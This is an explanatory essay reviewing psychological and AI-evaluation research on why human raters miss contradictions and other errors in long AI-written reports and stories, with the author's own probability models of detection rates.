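Huang and Staub's laboratory also recorded readers' eye movements and compared the errors that people noticed with those they missed. When readers missed an error, their eye movements generally showed no sign that they had registered it. This is more direct than comparing one group's reading times with another group's judgments. The result doesn't refute Singer and colleagues, since noticing a repeated "the" and noticing a contradiction in the plot may well depend on different processes. But it does mean that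 people can read smoothly past an error, and that software that tracks a rater's eye movements for hesitation would miss at least some of the errors the rater missed.

### Vanishing scarves and substituted actors

Film viewers have a similar task, because they have to join separate shots into one continuous scene. A continuity error is a detail that changes between shots when it should have stayed the same. For *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (1997), Levin and Simons made short films with deliberate continuity errors. In one film, two women sit talking at a table. Between shots, one woman's scarf disappears, the other's arms move and the plates change.

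Viewers who didn't know about the errors were told to pay close attention, but not to anything in particular. *Current Approaches to Change Blindness* (Simons, 2000) reports that such viewers consistently miss changes to less important objects across cuts. When Levin and Simons had people look for the errors, the missing scarf was the change they noticed most, according to *Demystifying visual awareness*. The scarf is close to the face, where viewers were probably already looking, which suggests that unwarned viewers missed the change even though they were looking toward it.

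In another film, one person began a simple action, such as getting up from a chair to answer the telephone, and a different actor took over at the cut. Of 40 viewers who didn't expect this, 67% failed to notice, although they could describe the action accurately. Simons and Levin's *Change blindness* adds that viewers told to look for changes had little trouble spotting them, even though only half of their films contained a substitution.

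The warning helped these viewers much more than the story experiments would suggest. The likely reason is that a film of one person answering a telephone contains very little to check, and the two halves of the change come one right after the other. Readers of Frick and Schüler's stories had to check each sentence against everything before it. A warning would probably help a rater of the bus report less than it helped these viewers, because the rater would have thousands of words to search.

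An experiment by Grimes, which Simons and Levin describe, is closer to the situation of a rater with several things to judge, because participants had another task besides looking for changes. They studied photographs for a memory test, knowing that details might change and that they should report any changes they saw. The changes happened while their eyes were moving from one object to another, and participants missed nearly 70% of the changes. Nobody noticed when two men exchanged hats of different colors, and only half noticed when two people exchanged heads.

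### Following the plot

Simons and Levin argue that viewers remember the gist of a scene and assume that if the gist hasn't changed, the details haven't either. This usually works well because many changes in detail don't matter, such as people on a busy street moving about or shifting their bags. Viewers notice changes to central objects more easily than changes to peripheral ones, although the actor experiment shows that they can miss central changes too. In the bus report, the purchase is central and the charging limit is a detail.

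Film editors relied on viewers missing inconsistencies between shots long before psychologists tested whether they do. The director Edward Dmytryk, whom Simons and Levin quote, thought that a viewer watching an actor's eyes would ignore a mismatched arm or hand nine times out of ten. He was estimating from experience, but experiments also find that viewers often miss such inconsistencies.

Simons points out that viewers who miss a change could have retained both versions of the detail and never compared them. Singer and colleagues' questions support the same explanation for text. Looking in the right place doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Effects of digital media technology-driven film and television scene design* cites eye-tracking research in which film viewers looked at much the same parts of the screen but understood the story differently. A record showing that a rater opened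 both sections of the bus report would therefore be weak evidence that the rater had compared them.

What viewers expect to happen next also seems to matter. In *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing* (Upadhyayula and Henderson, 2023), participants watched silent clips of about a minute from *1917*, a film without visible cuts. The picture occasionally jumped forward or backward in time by half a second or a second, and participants pressed a button when they noticed. The jumps happened during rapid eye movements, which hide the flicker that would otherwise make them obvious.

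In the first experiment, 30 viewers missed about 28% of the jumps, even though watching for them was their only task. They caught 77% of the backward jumps, which repeat something they had already seen, and 67% of the forward jumps, which skip ahead to where the film was already going. The false alarm rate was only 0.2%, so the difference did not arise because viewers pressed the button more freely for one kind of jump. Across this experiment and a second one with jumps of up to two seconds, people missed 10% to 30% of the jumps, depending on their size.

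A skipped second of film differs from a contradiction in a plot, but the comparison suggests that an error is harder to notice when it moves things in the expected direction. A report that spends 7,000 words arguing for electric buses leads the reader to expect a large order, which may make 65 seem plausible.

The stories in these experiments were under 200 words where the length is known, and the film clips lasted about a minute or less. None of the experiments used a whole film, series or novel. For full-length films, Simons and Levin rely on examples, such as the chess pieces that vanish between two shots in *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*. They write that almost every film contains continuity mistakes that most of the audience misses.

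People know about these mistakes because films have enormous audiences, and a single viewer can publicize an error. If one viewer in 10,000 notices a vanished chess piece in a popular film, someone will soon list the mistake. The chance that at least one of three raters notices an equally obscure error in a report is about 0.03%.

### Having a task and having a warning

The best-known demonstration of how a task affects attention is the gorilla experiment by Simons and Christopher Chabris, in which viewers counted basketball passes among players in white. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, about half of them failed to see a person in a gorilla suit who was on screen for nearly nine seconds and stopped to face the camera. Simons later made a new version of the video and found that expecting an unexpected event didn't help people see it.

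This suggests that general warnings may not help much. A rater who has learned to look for invented citations might be no better than anyone else at noticing conflicting statements about charging. The comparison is loose, because the gorilla was irrelevant to counting passes, whereas raters are supposed to look for contradictions, among other things.

Deliberate searching helps when people search for the right kind of thing. *Change blindness blindness* compared people who were looking for changes with people who came across them incidentally. The searchers missed fewer changes, and their advantage was greatest in complex scenes. But participants asked to predict how well people would do expected no difference between the two situations. A manager with the same intuition might see little point in assigning one rater only to look for contradictions, even though this should help most with complicated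 reports.

### The illusion of knowing

In 1982, Glenberg and colleagues named the equivalent problem in reading the "illusion of knowing", a reader's belief that they have understood a text when they haven't. They tested whether people who failed to find a contradiction in a text still rated their understanding of it as high. Such readers have no reason to reread the text, since nothing seems wrong.

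People who are good at finding inconsistencies tend to be good readers. In *Development and Validation of a Tool to Detect and Repair Text Inconsistencies*, scores on finding and repairing inconsistencies predicted reading comprehension and separated proficient readers from poor ones. It would therefore make sense to test raters for this skill before hiring them.

Frick and Schüler's procedure shows how easily the illusion of knowing could arise in practice. After every story, participants answered a yes-or-no question about its general content and immediately learned whether they were right. The researchers excluded anyone who got 40% or more of these questions wrong. The remaining participants regularly received confirmation that they were following the stories, but the questions never covered the fact on which the contradiction depended. Raters who pass similar attention checks could sincerely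 say that they read the bus report carefully and understood it, and still have missed the conflict over charging.

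## Human raters tested on long AI-written text

Researchers have rarely planted errors in long AI-written text and counted how many of them readers caught. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with two professional novelists, who caught about one error in seven. Readers of passages under 200 words had caught more than half of the contradictions. Length may not explain all of this apparent drop, because the novelists also worked fast, for little pay, on errors that a model had planted.

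### Two novelists and 1,000 planted errors

Li and colleagues built ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They also built an automated checker that uses o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, to count the contradictions in these stories. The checker extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and quotes both passages for each contradiction it finds.

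The human test was part of validating this checker. Another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, wrote 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors. The errors were split evenly among five categories, from inconsistent characters to mismatched facts. In one factual error, a man called Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6 and emerald eyes in paragraph 17.

Two professional web novelists studied the error categories and then looked for errors in the stories. They were told to read every story in full. For each error, they had to copy out both conflicting passages, name the type of error and explain the problem.

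Li and colleagues report two different results for the writers and don't explain the difference. In their discussion, human experts found 171 of the 1,000 errors (17.1%), but in their table the average is 138.5 (13.9%). The 171 is most likely the better writer's total, which would mean the other writer found 106. The discussion also gives recall in individual categories as 4.5% to 31.5%. That range is wider than the range of averages in the table, which suggests that it describes the writers separately. The automated checker found 550 errors (55%).

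| Type of error | Writers' average recall | Writers' average precision | Checker's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 24.2% | 89% | 60.5% |
| Time and plot logic | 20.3% | 46% | 60.0% |
| Narrative and style | 9.0% | 59% | 35.0% |
| World and setting | 9.0% | 69% | 57.0% |
| Factual detail | 6.8% | 84% | 62.5% |
| All types | 13.9% | 66% | 55.0% |

The writers did best on characters, perhaps because novelists pay attention to them. They did worst on factual details such as names, appearances and quantities, which were the checker's best category. The conflict between 40 and 65 buses would be an error of this kind. When the writers reported a factual error, they were usually right, but each reported only about 16 across 200 stories. Their difficulty seems to have been noticing factual errors rather than telling real ones from false ones.

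### Six minutes a story

The writers earned $1 per story and finished all 200 within two days. If they worked ten hours a day, they had six minutes for each story, including time to copy out passages and explain the errors.

Li and colleagues don't give the length of these 200 stories, but the model that wrote them averaged about 5,400 words on the benchmark's prompts. At the ordinary reading speed that Bowman and colleagues assumed, one story of that length would take at least 16 minutes to read, and all 200 would take at least 54 hours, which is longer than two full days. If the test stories were close to that length, the writers must have skimmed many of them, whatever their instructions said. At that length, they would also have earned less than $4 an hour if they had read every story properly.

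The number of errors they reported fits this explanation. Each writer reported about 210 errors, or roughly one per story, although the stories contained five on average. A writer could reach that total by skimming, or by reporting the first contradiction they found in each story and moving on. The 13.9% is therefore weak evidence about what attentive readers miss, but it is more useful as evidence about cheap, fast rating, because real raters often work quickly too.

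The planted errors also make the writers' scores uncertain, because Li and colleagues counted all of them as real errors and counted nothing else. If a writer reported a genuine contradiction that the model had made by accident, it counted as a false alarm, so the writers' precision may have been higher than 66%. Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. In a similar project, described below, human reviewers rejected about 30% of the contradictions that a model had produced. If the same share of Li and colleagues' planted errors were invalid, and the writers had rightly ignored them, the writers' recall would rise from 14% to about 20%. Shifts in tone and style are partly a matter of taste, but leaving out that category raises recall only to 15%.

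Planting five errors in a story also makes errors much more common than they are in good AI writing. The checker found an average of 0.09 errors in stories by GPT-5 with reasoning, or about one error in every eleven stories of 9,000 words each. The average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also a 2025 model, was 0.37. The real numbers must be higher because the checker misses many errors. Even so, a rater would read many sound stories between contradictions, and the novelists' test did not measure how well people stay alert for that long.

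### More errors in longer stories, and far apart

The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to the length of the story, so a story twice as long had about twice as many. Length predicted contradictions much better for some models than for others, with a correlation of 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open-weight Chinese model, but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Li and colleagues also measured how far each contradiction was from the fact it contradicted, as a share of the story's length. The average was 31% for contradictions about geography, 30% for dates and 24% for quantities. In a 9,000-word story, these are gaps of about 2,800, 2,700 and 2,100 words, compared with about 420 words for confusions of narrative perspective, such as a slip from "she" to "I".

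Most conflicts in AI-written stories are therefore much further apart than those in the reading experiments, where the gap was between 30 and 100 words. The two passages in the bus report are 7,000 words apart, more than three-quarters of its length, which is unusually far by this measure. Some averages were closer to that, such as 48% of the story's length for GPT-5's contradictions about dates. These averages include only conflicts that the automated checker caught, so the true averages are larger if it misses distant conflicts more often than close ones.

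### Fifteen minutes for a fairy tale

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, gave readers shorter stories and more time. They started with fairy tales, myths and other short stories by human authors. A model picked a fact from the first act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. In one resulting story, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon and further on pass under blooming branches in the morning mist.

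At least three people checked each proposed contradiction, and a majority had to accept it. This left 207 of about 300 stories. These and an equal number of unaltered stories make up the FlawedFictions dataset, which averages 731 words per story.

Nine undergraduates majoring in English read 50 of these stories, with three responses per story. They had to decide whether each story contained a continuity error and, if so, mark both the error and the passage it contradicted. Ahuja and colleagues allowed about 15 minutes per story and paid $5, plus a 30% bonus for students who got more than 70% of their verdicts right.

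The students gave the right verdict 76% of the time. They were right about 84% of the stories they called flawed (precision). They identified 64% of the flawed stories (recall) and accepted the other 36% as sound, even though the stories were short, the pay was reasonable and the students knew what kind of error to look for.

Some of the students' correct verdicts were also lucky. When the researchers gave credit for a flawed story only if the student had marked the right passages, the score fell from 76% to 68%. If half of the 50 stories were flawed, as in the full set, the students found the planted error in about 48% of the flawed stories. Readers of much shorter passages noticed a similar share of contradictions.

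The best model in the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also scored 76%, with a higher recall of 83% and a lower precision of 73%. The models often misinterpreted the text, for example by treating a character's bluff as a contradiction. The students rarely did this, and their mistakes were mostly overlooked details. The comparison with models is badly out of date, however. In Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best single AI system found 71 of 100 errors planted in psychology papers, though Litvak did not measure false alarms.

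Ahuja and colleagues also made a set of longer stories, of 1,200 to 4,000 words. Checking the planted errors in these stories was expensive and mentally taxing, so paid reviewers checked only a third of them and the lead author did the rest. Models did much worse on the longer stories, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet falling to 56%, barely better than guessing. The paper reports no human results for this set, so it is unclear whether the students would have declined as sharply.

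### Why the novelists did worse than the students

| | Li and colleagues | Ahuja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Two professional web novelists | Nine English majors |
| Stories | AI-written, perhaps 5,400 words | Human-written with AI changes, 731 words on average |
| Planted errors | Five per story on average | One contradiction in about half of the stories |
| Check of planted errors | None described | At least three people per story |
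| Time per story | About six minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Pay per story | $1 | $5 plus a possible bonus |
| Planted errors located | 14% | About 48% |

These two tests differ in almost every way that might affect the result. The novelists had longer stories, less time and lower pay, and any of these could explain most of the gap. Only their professional experience should have helped them, and it was clearly not enough to make up for the other differences.

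The gap also depends on what the rater has to do. The students only had to find one contradiction, whereas the novelists had to find all five. Suppose that a novelist had a 13.9% chance of catching each error in a story, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.139)^5 = 0.53$$

If the novelists had only had to judge each story "sound" or "flawed", they might therefore have rejected about half of the flawed stories, not far below the students' 64%. The true share could be lower if most of the errors they caught were in the same stories. The estimate also depends on there being five errors to find. With only one contradiction in the bus report, the chance of catching it would be 14% again.

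### A river view in Dubai

Both studies used readers with some literary training. Many rating projects instead hire crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to check brief AI-written hotel advertisements against longer descriptions of the hotels and mark any words that were wrong, misleading or impossible to confirm.

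Each worker judged ten advertisements, two of which were attention checks with an obvious error. One described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River to Liberty Island. Only 24% of the workers passed. The researchers had taken the usual precautions, including running three pilot studies and requiring workers to have an approval rate above 90%. They paid £8 an hour, and another £4.60 an hour to anyone who passed the checks.

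Inattention explains these failures much better than it explains why readers miss a subtle contradiction in a story. The advertisement was short and the description was available, so difficulty remembering distant facts is an unlikely cause. Anyone who had registered that the hotel was in Dubai should have objected to the mention of the Hudson.

The form of the task may also have mattered. In an earlier project with similar advertisements, workers only had to say whether a text contained an error and what kind, and about two-thirds passed the single attention check. The 24% pass rate in the later project was for passing two checks. If workers' chances on the two checks were independent, that would correspond to 49% on each, which is still below two-thirds. Marking the exact words may have been more demanding, but the two groups could also have differed in other ways.

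The workers also reported many errors that did not exist. Experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. These false reports were more common with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers marked a fact as wrong when they could not quickly find it in the description, although the instructions encouraged searching with Ctrl+F. Longer material can lead raters to reject correct statements as well as accept false ones. A hurried rater of the bus report could miss the conflict over charging and also mark a correct figure as wrong because its source was several pages away.

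### Poor records of how people rated

Most papers leave out the details that researchers would need to separate the effects of length, time, pay and expertise by comparing many published evaluations. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed, only 29% gave any information about pay, and about half included the guidelines that annotators followed. Half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 details that the reviewers looked for, even though the reviewers counted any mention, however vague.

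Only 6% of the papers described filtering out poor data, for example with attention checks. Such checks would have disqualified three-quarters of the workers in the hotel project. Other groups of annotators may be much more careful, but researchers cannot tell without a check. About half of the papers with more than one annotator reported how well the annotators agreed.

Researchers also usually chose the number of samples out of habit. The median was 170, and none of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. A study with 170 judgments may be large enough to show that one model writes much better than another, but too small to show that raters find a few more errors when given an extra ten minutes.

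Many researchers avoid these difficulties by not using human raters. *LongEval* (2023) found that 73% of 162 papers on long AI-written summaries had no human evaluation.

### Varying one condition at a time

A good test of how length affects error detection would show people the same errors in shorter and longer documents, with the same time per page. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating length, but its longest text had only 150 words. The researchers paid 24 professionals $70 an hour to judge AI answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Seven of the answers had sound reasoning but a wrong conclusion.

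The participants rejected an estimated 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length explanations may help people think critically. This is hard to establish from seven wrong answers, with only two or three of each length. Each question also came with an answer of only one length, so the medium group may just have had easier questions. The estimates are also imprecise, with ranges of roughly 13% to 42% for short answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. More strikingly, well-paid professionals often accepted a conclusion that did not follow from the reasoning directly above it.

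Tests of AI models are little help in predicting how length affects human raters, because the decline that Ahuja and colleagues saw in longer stories does not hold for every task. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided several sets of outputs into four groups by length and found that AI judges became less accurate on longer outputs in some sets but not in others.

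Most evidence on effort comes from observing how much people choose to read. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of documents and picked the one that seemed more human. In 76% of their responses, they had not expanded either document to see the full text, so giving raters access to a whole document does not guarantee that they will open it. The fastest quarter of responses took less than 10.6 seconds and were close to an even split, while slower judges showed more of a preference. Reading longer may not have caused this difference, because the judges set their own pace and the slower ones may have been more careful to begin with. The judges were also giving an overall impression, not searching for errors.

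Other researchers shorten the material in advance. In *The Art of Audience Engagement* (2025), 60 people rated the rhetoric of scientific talks after reading only 20% of the text. Internal tests had suggested that raters would struggle to read the full speeches. A half-page sample may be enough to judge a speaker's style, but not to find contradictions.

General reviews give some guidance on pay, though not specifically for long documents. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) says that bonuses for good performance can improve annotation, depending on how hard the task is and how clear the criteria are. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) warns that large bonuses may not lead to better work. *Counting on Consensus* also advises against a flat price per item when some items are more complex than others. The novelists' $1 per story illustrates the problem, since the quickest way to earn more per hour was to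 read less.

Checking long texts carefully costs much more. *FABLES* (2024) spent $5,200 on having people verify 3,158 claims from AI-written summaries of 26 books and give evidence for each verdict. That is about $1.65 per claim, more than Li and colleagues paid for a whole story. The *FABLES* procedure was also more demanding, so the comparison cannot show the effect of better pay alone.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested expertise more directly by paying five experts an average of $31 an hour to judge long AI-written research reports, mostly in computer science. The experts took 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three reports, far more time than the novelists' six minutes per story. Two experts comparing the same pair of reports still agreed only 55% of the time, although the researchers counted a tie from one expert and a preference from the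 other as a disagreement.

Hwang and colleagues compared near-experts, who judged reports close to their own field, with deep experts, who judged answers to questions they had written themselves on topics they knew intimately. The near-experts' preferences matched an AI judge's scores 65% of the time, and the deep experts' preferences matched 57% of the time. Near-experts were also more likely to defer to the AI when asked to reconsider disagreements about which paragraphs were relevant. Deeper knowledge therefore seems to make people more independent of the AI judge, but it is unclear whether it makes them more accurate, because the reports contained no planted errors and the two groups had different questions.

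*DeepFact* (2026) used planted errors to test experts. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to verify important claims from AI-written research reports, and hid claims with known answers among them. Some of the hidden claims cited the wrong source, while others misread the evidence or generalized too far from it. Because the researchers knew the answers, they could count an expert's mistakes instead of only measuring disagreement, and they concluded that expert verification was unreliable. But the specialists checked one claim at a time against its sources, so the study, like Jain and colleagues' experiments with single sentences, did not test whether they would notice two conflicting claims.

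## How the chance of catching errors changes with length

Tests on people have not yet isolated the effect of length, but part of it follows from arithmetic. The model below is the author's illustration, not a published result. It assumes a rater either attends to a sentence or doesn't.

### Pairs of sentences

At 15 words per sentence, the 9,000-word bus report has 600 sentences, and any of them could contain a local error. An inconsistency needs two sentences, and $n$ sentences form

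$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. For the bus report that makes 179,700 pairs that could conflict. A report twice as long has 719,400, about four times as many.

Ahuja and colleagues describe the number of possible contradictions as "at least" quadratic in the number of sentences. It can grow faster because some contradictions involve more than two sentences. Suppose the bus report gave the depot's capacity as 4 megawatts in section 2, each charger's draw as 100 kilowatts in section 5, and the number of buses charging at once as 65 in section 9. Any two of these figures could be correct, but not all three. The report contains almost 36 million sets of three sentences.

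Errors grow more slowly than the number of pairs of statements to compare. In the AI-written stories that Li and colleagues studied, doubling the length quadrupled the pairs but only roughly doubled the contradictions. Raters also don't check the pairs one by one, because a new sentence reminds them of related facts.

The number of pairs matters more for software that compares all of them. Ahuja and colleagues tried a program that checked every ordered pair of sentences in their short stories. It flagged all the flawed stories, but also nearly all the sound ones, and it identified the right passages in only 2% of the flawed stories. Two sentences can seem to contradict each other in isolation but be consistent in context. A checker that wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000 would raise about 18 false alarms on the bus report.

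### Reading part of a report

A rater who attends to a random fraction $f$ of the sentences has a chance $f$ of seeing any particular local error. To catch an inconsistency between two sentences, the rater has to see both, which happens with probability of about $f^2$. Someone who reads 300 of 600 sentences covers 44,850 of the 179,700 pairs of sentences, or 25%. If the conflict involves three sentences, the rater sees all three only about 12.5% of the time.

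Raters who look at every line still don't take in all of the text. *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading* cites research in which people's minds wandered for around 20–40% of their reading time. If raters miss that share of sentences at random, they take in both of the conflicting sentences in only 36–64% of inconsistencies. These figures are upper limits on recall, because a rater can take in both sentences and still miss the conflict.

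When raters have fixed time, $f$ falls as the output gets longer. The table assumes one inconsistency per 150 sentences and a rater with time for 300 sentences.

| Sentences in the report | Inconsistencies | Share with both halves read | Inconsistencies the rater could notice, on average | Chance that there is at least one to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 600 | 4 | 25% | 1 | 68% |
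| 1,200 | 8 | 6% | 0.5 | 40% |

The longest report contains four times as many inconsistencies as the shortest, but the rater has only a quarter as many chances to notice one as in the shortest report. However, if the number of local errors also grows in proportion to length, a rater who reads 300 sentences sees the same number of local errors on average in a report of any length.

### More errors noticed and more missed

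Suppose instead that raters get more time for longer outputs, so that their recall for each error, $d$, stays the same. If a rater catches each of $k$ errors independently, the chance of noticing none is

$$(1-d)^k$$

The table uses $d = 0.139$, the two novelists' average recall.

| Errors in the output | Chance of noticing none | Errors noticed on average | Errors missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
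| 1 | 86% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 47% | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 22% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.8 | 17.2 |

As the number of errors grows, the rater becomes more likely to notice at least one, but also misses more errors in total. Each extra error gives the rater another chance to notice a problem, but recall is so low that the rater has an 86% chance of missing it.

Raters would find at least one error in 53% of reports with five errors and 78% of reports with ten. But if the department corrected every error the rater noticed in a report with ten, almost nine would remain on average. A manager who tracked only how often raters found an error might therefore wrongly conclude that they cope well with long reports.

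Evaluators may catch a smaller share of errors in longer texts even when they have enough time. Ahuja and colleagues tested 14 AI models on short stories of 132 to 1,236 words, and all 14 tended to do slightly worse on the longer ones. The correlations were weak, between −0.03 and −0.20, and the researchers did not run the same analysis on people.

### Choosing between two reports

Training often relies on comparisons, so a rater's ability to choose the better of two outputs matters too. Report A has four errors and report B, which is the same length, has eight. The rater prefers whichever has fewer noticed errors and tosses a coin if the numbers are equal. The chance of noticing exactly $j$ of $k$ errors is

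$$\binom{k}{j} d^{\,j} (1-d)^{k-j}$$

At the novelists' recall, this gives:

| Errors noticed | Report A (four errors) | Report B (eight errors) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 30% |
| One | 35% | 39% |
| Two | 9% | 22% |
| Three or more | 1% | 9% |

The rater picks A outright after noticing fewer errors in it. This happens with none in A and at least one in B (probability 0.384), one in A and at least two in B (0.109), or higher numbers in both (0.008). These add up to 0.501. The numbers are equal at zero (0.166), at one (0.138) or at two or more (0.020), a total of 0.324. Half of the ties go to A, so

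$$P(\text{choosing A}) = 0.501 + \frac{0.324}{2} = 0.663$$

The rater picks the better report about 66% of the time, although B has twice as many errors. In about 18% of comparisons, the rater notices more errors in the better report. With 50% recall, close to that of the English students on short stories, the rater would be right 87% of the time.

The result changes if B is also twice as long and the rater has a fixed amount of time. Suppose that all the errors are inconsistencies, A has 600 sentences, B has 1,200, and the rater reads 300 random sentences of each. Even a rater who notices every conflict when they have read both halves of it will choose A only about 34% of the time. On average, they read both halves of 1 conflict in A but only 0.5 in B, so B seems cleaner. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to prefer the report with more contradictions.

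### Skimming, clusters and false alarms

Many real raters start at the beginning rather than reading random sentences, and for some errors this works better than the model predicts. For six of the seven kinds of contradiction whose positions Li and colleagues measured, the original fact came on average 20–24% of the way through the story, and the contradiction 34–49%. A rater who read only the first half would probably see both parts of more than a quarter of these. The same rater would miss the conflict in the bus report, because section 9 comes near the end.

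Choosing passages by subject can help much more than choosing them at random. A rater who found and read every passage about charging might cover 10% of the bus report and still see the whole conflict, whereas reading a random 10% would give a 1% chance of seeing it. But the rater would need a reason to choose charging over passenger numbers or maintenance costs.

Errors are not independent. Li and colleagues found that stories with more errors in factual details also tended to have more errors about characters (a correlation of 0.30), the story's world (0.26) and its timeline (0.18). Some outputs are therefore much worse than others of the same length. This makes the worst ones easier to reject and the number of errors harder to predict from length.

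Catches probably also cluster, because a rater who is skimming misses nearly everything. Suppose a rater skims half of all outputs and notices nothing in them, but catches 27.8% of errors in the others. Average recall is still 13.9%, but the chance of noticing none of ten errors in an output rises from 22% to 52%. Adding more errors would barely lower that chance, because the rater notices none in the skimmed outputs, however many they contain. However, finding one contradiction may put a rater on guard, as it seemed to do for readers of the story about Tom and the news, which would raise recall for later errors.

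The model also treats all errors as equally easy to notice. Serious errors may be easier to notice, in which case a low average recall would matter less. Existing tests provide little evidence on this. When Ahuja and colleagues planted errors, they kept only contradictions of moderately important facts, because contradicting a central one could turn a story into nonsense. Their students' recall therefore doesn't measure how often readers catch the most glaring errors.

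Readers don't always notice important errors. In *Little Red Riding Hood*, the wolf meets the girl in the forest but doesn't eat her until he has run to her grandmother's house and put on a disguise. Ahuja and colleagues list this among the plot holes that damage a story's logic, but the tale has remained popular. For a city buying buses, an error's importance depends on what it would cost, which may have little to do with how odd the sentence containing it sounds.

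Raters also report errors that don't exist. Each novelist made about 72 such reports over 200 stories, or 0.36 per story. If raters make false alarms at this rate on both reports in the comparison, the chance of choosing A falls only from 66% to 64%. False alarms matter more when a rater judges one output at a time. If false alarms occur independently, a rater who rejects any story with a reported error would reject about 30% of flawless stories, and 51% of flawless stories twice as long.

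Some apparent false alarms point to real errors. When AI models flagged errors in the original stories, which Ahuja and colleagues had assumed were sound, human reviewers accepted 8 of 37 reports from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4 of 17 from OpenAI's o3-mini. They accepted far fewer from two other models, so the number of apparent false alarms that turn out to be real errors depends heavily on which model does the checking.

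### Long periods of attention

People who watch for occasional signals tend to catch fewer of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the experiments back to Norman Mackworth, who found in 1948 that detection declined reliably after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay close attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline.

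*Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically appears within the first 20–35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. Reading the bus report normally can take longer than that, so a rater's attention could start to decline before section 9. In the model, recall would then be lower for later errors. If it halved for the last five of ten errors, the chance of missing all ten would rise from 22% to 33%. The halving is only an example, since nobody has measured the size of this effect for contradictions in text.

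To explain the decline, researchers distinguish people's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before they report one). A stricter criterion reduces both correct reports and false alarms. Early researchers mostly attributed the decline to a stricter criterion. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity often falls too. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many tasks produce hardly any false alarms from the start. If false alarms can't fall further, a stricter criterion reduces only correct reports, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

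Klein and Feltmate accept that some of the measured loss of sensitivity is an artefact, but think it goes too far to reject the loss in all tasks. They add that people may also stop attending for short periods. When researchers reanalysed one large set of results with a method that allowed for such lapses, the lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

In long outputs, lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion reduces $d$, which affects the detection of local errors and inconsistencies similarly. Lapses in attention reduce $f$, which affects the detection of inconsistencies more. If a rater's attention falls from 80% of sentences to 60%, the rater can catch a quarter fewer local errors and 44% fewer inconsistencies.

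There is good reason to doubt that the laboratory results carry over to reading. Most of the signals in these experiments were brief, and anyone who looked away missed them. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays in place. The sentences in a report stay on the page, so raters can take a break or go back and reread them. A rater who must get through dozens of reports in one sitting is probably more like Mackworth's observers than one who has a single report and plenty of time.

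### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and researchers vary how many of the images contain one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes miss rates that rise from 10% to 30–40% or more when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

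Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

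This makes it doubtful that the novelists' recall applies to good AI writing, where errors are much rarer than in their test stories. If rarity cut recall in the same proportion as in the visual experiments, recall would fall from 13.9% to about 10%, and the chance of noticing none of five errors would rise from 47% to 59%. Length itself shouldn't have much effect on how rare errors are. If the number of errors grows in proportion to length, a long output has as many per page as a short one, so their rarity depends mainly on how good the model is.

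A rater usually looks for several kinds of error at once and may be most likely to miss the rarest kind. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people searching for several targets found each one more easily the more often it appeared, and that reward weakened this effect. A rater who keeps finding clumsy sentences might therefore get better at spotting them but overlook a single contradiction, unless catching contradictions earns a larger reward.

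Whether this prediction holds may depend on feedback. The shift in criterion was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, perhaps because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Raters who never hear about their misses may be affected less. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to put borderline cases in the category that had become rare. A rater who rarely finds a contradiction might similarly start reporting sentences that are merely vague.

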